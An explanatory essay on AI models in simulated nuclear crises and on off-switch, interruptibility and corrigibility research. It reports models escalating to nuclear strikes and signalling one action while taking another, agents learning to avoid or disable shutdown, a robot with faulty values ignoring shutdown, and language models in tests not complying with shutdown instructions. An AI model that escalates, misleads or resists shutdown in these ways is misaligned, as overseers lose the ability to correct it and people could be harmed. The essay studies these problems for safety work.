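GPT-4 Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models date from 2023 or earlier and have long been superseded, so these results are only a starting point for understanding current systems.

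### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, whose prisoner's dilemma tournaments appear in the previous section, put newer models into a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

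The ladder had 30 rungs. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but the program gave each rung a value. Some examples:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −5 | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 350 | Target the rival's forces with nuclear weapons and demand withdrawal |
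| 450 | Carry out a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear weapons and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal was the state's declared intention, but the action could differ from it. Rivals saw the signal only after making their own move, so it could influence only later turns.

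The state that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs. A five-point lead won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the state with more territory would win, but in eleven of them one state won with a five-point lead.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
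|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last three rows are shares of the 14 times that each model played a side, counting both sides when it played itself.

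### How often they used nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of a strategic attack, meaning one on the rival's cities, in 76%. The 95% figure counts every action from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950, so a state that threatened cities without firing anything still counts as having used a tactical weapon. A game also counts if only one side reached that level. The models reached 450 or higher in 32 of the 42 times they played a side, or about three quarters. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives roughly this lower figure as the share of games, which may explain why press reports disagree.

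Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a scenario whose instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and a rule that simulates accidents raised both to 1000, the value for full nuclear war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's behaviour. That is a fair objection to the totals, but Payne does explain in the text what GPT-5.2 had chosen. Some readers missed this explanation, including Jacobs, whose *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describes the accidents as the models' choices.

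No model chose one of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action they took was to return forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. The models sometimes reduced the violence. After an action at the nuclear level (125 or higher), the opponent chose a lower rung in 25% of cases. For actions at 450 or higher, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

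### Misread signals

A state may take an ambiguous signal as a sign of attack and respond in a way that confirms the other side's fears. In Payne's study, the models forecast their opponents' actions, which allows a direct test of this misreading. Gemini expected actions that were on average 55 points higher than the ones its opponents took, so it tended to expect more hostility than it met. Claude was close to correct on average, and GPT-5.2 expected actions 43 points too low. Only Gemini's forecasts are evidence of hostile misreading, and they don't show that the misreading caused it to escalate.

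Some of the most damaging errors came from mistaking real threats for bluffs. GPT-5.2 often signalled stronger action than it took, and Gemini learned to dismiss its warnings. Near the end of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and GPT-5.2 then chose multiple nuclear strikes.

Claude's signals were hard to read for a different reason. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At levels between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had signaled. A counterpart that had learned to trust Claude's signals at low levels was therefore badly prepared when the conflict became more serious.

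### Accidents that look like intent

Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or higher, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three rungs. A three-rung increase could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) into a tactical strike (450). Only the state whose action was raised learned that this was an accident. There were 46 accidents, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one.

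The prompts invited models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none did so explicitly. In the examples Payne gives, the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". These examples are better evidence of hostile misreading than the forecasts are, because the program recorded which actions were accidental. But Payne does not report how often rivals considered that an action might have been an accident.

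If the models knew that accidents were possible, they had good reason to consider an accident when an action went beyond the signal. By the paper's approximate counts, this clearly happened about 105 times, and the 46 accidents could account for up to 44% of these cases. Accidents may also make the models look more dishonest than they were. In one turn, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1000, so the paper's list shows a signal of 725 and an action of 1000.

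Announcing an accident is only a partial remedy, because an attacker can claim one too. In an invented example, 40% of unexpected escalations are accidents. States announce 90% of real accidents, and half of the states that escalated deliberately claim an accident as well. After such a claim, the probability of an accident is

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 55%.

If the state also pulls its forces back, and we assume that 90% of honest states and 10% of dishonest ones would do so, the probability rises to 92%. Withdrawal is much better evidence than words because an attacker who withdraws gives up what the attack was meant to gain. A state that has had an accident should therefore say so and immediately reverse what it can, as a contrite player does in the prisoner's dilemma.

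### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached 450 or higher all eight times it played a side in a game with a deadline, compared with one of six times in games without one. In one game, it was behind on the final turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then carried out a tactical nuclear strike and won. Any player has less reason for restraint in a round it knows is the last, because nobody can punish it afterwards.

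The games with deadlines also had higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Claude's average action level hardly differed between the two sets of games (187 and 198), so neither deadlines nor higher stakes made every model more aggressive. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

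A model that is cautious in an open-ended test may behave differently when time is running out, so anyone who tests a model for use in crises should do so both with and without a deadline.

### No attractive way down

The rules of Payne's game help explain why no model made a concession. If one state wages all-out conventional war (100) while the other returns to its starting positions (0), the gap is 100. If the second state makes a symbolic concession instead (−5), the gap is 105, so it loses slightly more territory and gets nothing in return. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement could leave both better off.

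The instructions also discouraged concessions. One scenario included a warning that appearing weak would set off a "cascade of defections" among allies. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but included the line "all options must be considered". The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how these models would act if a compromise were available.

The rules did not force the models to escalate, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). In one game that Claude later won, its instructions called for a first strike, but it opened by returning to its starting positions because it considered the intelligence too uncertain.

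Rivera and colleagues' simulation offered more attractive alternatives. Disarmament improved a nation's political stability and influence abroad, yet all five models still armed themselves. The lack of a good alternative can't fully explain why they did so, at least for those older models.

### Comparison with human experts

Payne describes the rate of nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards. Those standards come from real crises, in which leaders risked millions of lives, so it would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game.

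*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or stated a team's actions directly. The simulated players barely interacted with each other, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or personal preferences.

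Payne summarises this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The finding is less clear-cut than that, because a choice in the set-up that had nothing to do with the crisis changed the result. The study also used older models than Payne did, so it can't show how people would compare with GPT-5.2.

### When nobody is on board

People may also misread each other when machines act for them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, an American research institute, in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

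The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. A government that sends a crewed ship into disputed waters shows it is willing to risk lives, and an opponent who attacks the ship knows that deaths will make retaliation likely. An uncrewed ship shows less commitment and is easier to sink without starting a war. But the two sides may disagree about how serious an act sinking it would be.

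Players also used the degree of autonomy as a signal. Switching a system to act on its own can show resolve because it gives up some control. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. Switching also removes time for correcting an error. In a hypothetical case where two systems each respond to the other within 2 seconds by escalating one rung, they climb ten rungs within 20 seconds, long before a human could answer a referral. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars".

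Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A targeting system might not recognize a pause that a human officer would take as an offer. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that machines will also have to deter each other, as well as people. The evidence is thin, since it comes largely from a single wargame. Laird, who co-wrote the RAND report, writes in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that AI's effect on future battlefields remains unclear.

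### From the game to a real crisis

The instructions are the most obvious reason to doubt these simulations. Claude once explained a nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'", so it was at least partly following its briefing. Payne responds that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. This shows that the instructions did not determine everything, but they could still have made all three models more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a prompt, running it again or using Japanese changed models' decisions.

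The models' training texts could have a similar effect. Rivera and colleagues suggest that research on international relations covers how conflicts escalate more than how they end, and Payne notes that Cold War strategists often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Thrillers about nuclear crises tend to build towards a climax. A model that escalates may be continuing a familiar kind of story. One could test this by keeping the rules but replacing missiles and cities with neutral labels. If the models then escalated much less, the story would be a large part of the cause.

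Finally, simulated crises put no lives at risk. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions had real consequences, but it is unclear whether the models treated them as real. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that models may not understand stakes the way people do. Payne's rules count territory and military forces but not deaths, so they don't help answer this question. Human wargamers face no real consequences either, but Rivera and colleagues report that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were.

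Follow-up work has not resolved these doubts. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls Payne's study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They argue that the cause of the escalation is still unknown and needs research.

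Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to do harm by advising leaders who have little time. Zhao expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when decisions are very urgent, and GPT-5.2's record suggests that a model's advice may be least restrained under those conditions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could also speed up escalation between human leaders and overwhelm them with information.

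### What reduced escalation

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame design. Other comparisons suggest roughly how large such effects can be, but none is a controlled test.

| Comparison | Less restrained | More restrained |
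|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions, without and with safety training (GPT-4 Base and GPT-4, neutral scenario) | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 reaches 450 or higher, with and without a deadline | 8 of 8 | 1 of 6 |

GPT-4 Base also received less information about past actions than GPT-4, so training may not explain the whole difference. Restraint also had a disadvantage in Payne's game, since GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. If a designer only instructs a model to be peaceful, aggressive counterparts may therefore exploit it.

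Changing the choices available to the model might work better. A simulation could add a ceasefire that benefits both sides, a way to verify that an escalation was accidental, and a rule that extends the deadline while the two sides are talking. The same ladder could include small, announced concessions of the kind Osgood proposed. Researchers could add these changes one at a time to Payne's game, whose code is public, and count how many games still reach a nuclear strike.

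## Agents that can be interrupted, and overseers who fall silent

A person who sees a robot heading for trouble can press its stop button. If the robot learns from experience, it also learns from these interruptions and may come to behave in ways that prevent them. The opposite problem arises when the robot asks its overseer for a decision and gets no answer.

### What a robot learns from its stop button

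In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more numerical reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns this way. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the walk to the door, outdoor work yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

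This robot merely avoids the place where people stop it. Another might learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong want agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in the world around it. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- a function that determines when to interrupt the agent, for example when an operator sends a signal or the robot reaches the edge of a cliff;
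- an interruption policy, which is what the agent does instead, such as standing still or stepping back;
- a number θ, which is the probability that the agent actually switches to this policy when the function calls for it.

θ has to approach 1 over time, but it usually can't be 1 from the start. If people stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never find out what outdoor work is worth. The button must therefore sometimes fail. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong analyse, θ is 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button still fails 7% of the time after a million steps, and with c = 0.1, it fails 0.7% of the time. Neither is acceptable at the edge of a real cliff, so a robot like this should do its exploring somewhere safe.

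An agent is *safely interruptible* if its learned behaviour converges on the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again. The warehouse robot would keep going outside and would let the human bring it in when it rained.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table that estimates, for each action in each situation, how much reward will follow. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action a little towards a target:

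- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest estimate for any action in the new situation
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the action the agent takes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, and the button replaces its next action with "shut down", which earns nothing. Q-learning estimates the value of stepping outside from the best action available there, carrying a box, even though the robot did something else. Sarsa uses the action that followed, which is "shut down" half the time, so its estimate for stepping outside falls by half. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. To fix Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong calculate its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had pressed the button.

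The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring, that there are finitely many situations, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A robot that can break itself doesn't meet the last assumption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that the result also depends on overriding the agent's action. If a human instead held the robot in place while it tried to carry a box, the lost reward would count against carrying boxes, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the outdoors too. Policy gradient methods, which are commonly used to train language models, have the same problem as Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

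Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, so it effectively disregards the possibility that somebody will stop it and does not prepare for a stop. If the warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot should put down its box at 1:59 instead of starting across the loading bay. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open and think it may need a completely different solution.

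### Stopping one car teaches another

When several agents learn together, each can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front and Bob's behind. Each car gets a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

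Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them, and he can't slow down safely on a snowy road. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not be enough, because Bob's car has learned from interruptions of Adam's.

The definition for a single agent compares its behaviour with the best possible behaviour. With several agents, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, and they may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn at each step. It has two conditions:

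1. Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every situation again and again.
2. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action, what an agent learns from a step must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. *Joint-action learners* see what every agent did and keep an estimate for each combination of actions. They satisfy the definition if they use a rule such as Q-learning and explore enough. *Independent learners* see only their own actions and do not satisfy the definition.

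The proof uses a simple game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose B prefers 1 but chooses 0 in 10% of rounds to explore (an invented figure). When A chooses 0, it succeeds 10% of the time. If humans force B to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, that falls to 1%. Unlike a joint-action learner, an independent learner doesn't see that B chose 1, so it only learns that 0 has become a worse choice.

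Even joint-action learners may not solve Adam's problem. To choose an action, Bob's car has to predict what Adam's car will do. If it predicts that Adam's car will brake less when followed closely, it still gains by tailgating. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions let interruptions influence learning again, and that the definition would have to cover the predictions too.

For independent learners, they propose signalling to every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting experience can distort learning. If a robot slips on one in five trips across a wet floor, and a human steps in each time, deleting those trips will make the floor look perfectly safe to the robot.

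El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an interruption depends only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome. This is a strong assumption, because people often intervene when they see an outcome they don't like. Deletion also discards more data as the group grows. If humans interrupt each of 100 cars independently in 2% of steps (invented figures), 87% of steps contain at least one interruption, and the cars would have to discard all of those steps.

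### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning the wrong lesson from being interrupted, but it does not give the agent a reason to want human oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that tries to do what a human wants would choose to leave its off switch working.

The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows how good the act would be, but the robot does not. In this invented example, the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

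| Robot's choice | Average if the act is good | Average if the act is bad | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |

Waiting for a faultless human is worth 6 because the human allows the act only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to keep the switch.

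The last row follows from a formula by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, which allows for any error rate:

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 2

(Their main theorem has a misprint in the second term, but the proof gives it correctly.) At this error rate, the robot gains nothing by asking. It also gains nothing by asking an overseer who approves everything, because it then does what it would have done alone.

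When the good and bad outcomes are equally large and the robot leans towards acting, it should wait for the human's decision if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to a human who errs up to 40% of the time. One that is 99% confident should accept an error rate of at most 1%, which few people achieve. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly 99% confident will override people just as readily, and one with too little confidence will be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err less often when more is at stake, which makes it more worthwhile to ask them about important decisions.

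### What if the robot has the wrong values?

The result assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, its reward function has a sign error, so it values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. If the human tells this robot to shut down, it correctly infers that the risky action would have the bad outcome, and it carries on because it values that outcome so highly. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average score by 2.5 points. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

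Carey finds that a simple hard-coded shutdown does better. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice, which earns an average of 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can take a route where the button does not work. The button and the robot's access to it therefore need protection that does not depend on the robot's values. Researchers have also reported tests in which language models did not comply with shutdown instructions.

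*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to serve the human, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate goal with more weight than everything else. The other goals, in descending order of weight, are keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for a failure to wait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for values under which no amount of one good can outweigh another.

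An agent like Nayebi's waits however often the human errs, so it would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi proves that neither obedience nor benefit implies the other, and his guarantee of benefit requires a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever the act looks worse than stopping. The two approaches disagree mainly about whether an agent should always defer to an overseer who may be wrong. An agent that allows for human error may wrongly overrule a good overseer, while one that always defers is only as good as its overseer. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes a debate about whether a robot's willingness to disobey is desirable. For agents whose values nobody can check, deference seems the safer choice, since people can replace a poor overseer more easily than they can correct an agent that overrules them.

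### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

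| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best plan is to run old code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

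The assistant could avoid this by saying which code it has. The user would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can report everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial reports don't always help and can even make the assistant defer less. An agent that asks for permission should therefore state all the relevant facts in a form the overseer can understand.

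Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original result also depends on human feedback carrying no penalty. In the example with a faultless human, asking is worth 4 points more than acting before any penalty, so the robot should act alone if the penalty for asking is more than 4 points.

### When the overseer does not answer

The off-switch game has no move for an overseer who is asleep or has lost the connection. A designer can build the robot to go ahead unless somebody stops it, or to go ahead only if somebody approves, and the two designs behave differently only when the overseer doesn't respond.

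In the example, if the overseer never answers, going ahead earns 2 points on average and doing nothing earns 0. If a bad act loses 100 points instead of 10, the average for going ahead falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. It therefore makes sense to require approval for anything that could do serious or permanent harm, and to let the agent carry on with minor steps it can undo.

An agent whose overseer falls silent might try to infer what the overseer would have wanted. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns human preferences shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have requested it. One condition is that the agent knows everything the human has observed, which is unlikely when the two have lost contact. If the agent had a fault like the one in Carey's example, it would also be making the decision when nobody could correct it.

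Aviation uses a default that everyone knows in advance. Section 91.185 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations covers pilots whose radio fails while they are flying under instrument flight rules, which rely on air traffic control to keep aircraft apart. In good visibility, the pilot continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot takes the first of these routes that exists:

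1. the route in the last clearance, or, if the controller was steering the aircraft towards a point, straight to that point;
2. the route the controller said to expect;
3. the route in the flight plan.

If the radio fails, the pilot flies each part of the route at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that part, and the one the controller said to expect. Suppose the radio fails after a controller has assigned 8,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 12,000 feet in ten minutes, and the minimum ahead is 9,000 feet. Under the FAA's guidance, the pilot flies that part at 9,000 feet and starts climbing to 12,000 feet when the ten minutes are up. The rule also covers when to start the approach.

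The controller knows the same rule and can keep other aircraft out of the way without hearing from the pilot. The pilot can also set the aircraft's transponder to 7600, the code for radio failure, so the controller doesn't have to guess why the pilot is silent. The default may not be the best plan for that flight, but a slightly shorter route that nobody expected would be more dangerous.

A drone that loses its control link has no pilot on board to apply such a rule, so somebody has to program its response beforehand. Large uncrewed aircraft typically follow a set route and transmit the code 7400. US controllers who see this code look up the lost-link procedure in the document that authorised the flight, then clear the way for the aircraft.

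The rules for small drones leave more to the operator. US rules require the pilot to ensure that a drone poses no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason, but don't prescribe a manoeuvre. EU product rules for several classes of drone require a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost link, or to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Many drones respond to a lost link by climbing to a preset height and flying straight home. A drone set to 30 metres will hit a 40-metre building in its path, so the pilot has to check the preset height at each site.

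Software agents could use a similar arrangement. Suppose an agent has reserved 20 train seats and needs approval to pay for them. Its operator could specify that if nobody replies within 30 minutes, the agent asks a named second person, and after an hour it releases the seats and saves its work. If the railway and the travellers knew about these limits, they could plan around them. Without a time limit, the agent might hold the seats indefinitely, much as Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets while they waited for overloaded remote assistants. The agent should never count silence as consent, because that would give it an incentive to ask when nobody is there to answer.

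With regular check-ins, an agent can learn that its overseer has fallen silent before it needs a decision. But an automatic message from the overseer's computer shows only that the connection works. Some trains therefore require the driver to press a button or pedal at intervals, and brake if the driver does not.

### Three ways to stop a machine

If the default is to stop, somebody has to decide how the agent should stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column, which is not part of the standard, gives a rough equivalent for software agents.

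| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its motors lose power immediately | Kill the program |
| 1 | It brakes under power, then loses power | Let it finish or undo the current step, then kill it |
| 2 | It brakes under power, which stays on | Pause it and leave its access in place |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it deliberately.

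Category 0 needs the least from a machine that may be faulty, but cutting the power can endanger other people. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning if its brake needs electricity, and a magnetic crane drops its load. A drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres hits the ground 2.5 seconds later at almost 90 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Killing a program can have similar effects. If it was moving money between two accounts, it may have debited one and not yet credited the other. If it had locked a shared file, other programs may be unable to use it.

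Category 1 avoids much of this, but it relies for a little longer on a control system that may have failed. Engineers can add an independent timer that cuts the power if the machine has not stopped in time. A software agent could likewise get ten seconds to finish or undo its current step before another program kills it. The agent should have no access to the timer, because a faulty agent could keep extending its deadline.

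### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, so a button that cuts the power would not comply if that is dangerous. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An overseer who approves everything because of this bias adds nothing in the off-switch example.

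These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 does not apply directly to most cars, aircraft and ships, which have their own EU legislation, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

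Article 14 does not specify what a system should do when its overseer fails to respond. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, which should make silence less common. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make systems robust. It therefore leaves the companies that build and use these systems to decide how long a system waits for a response and what it does if none comes. They would do well to publish both decisions so that others can plan around them.
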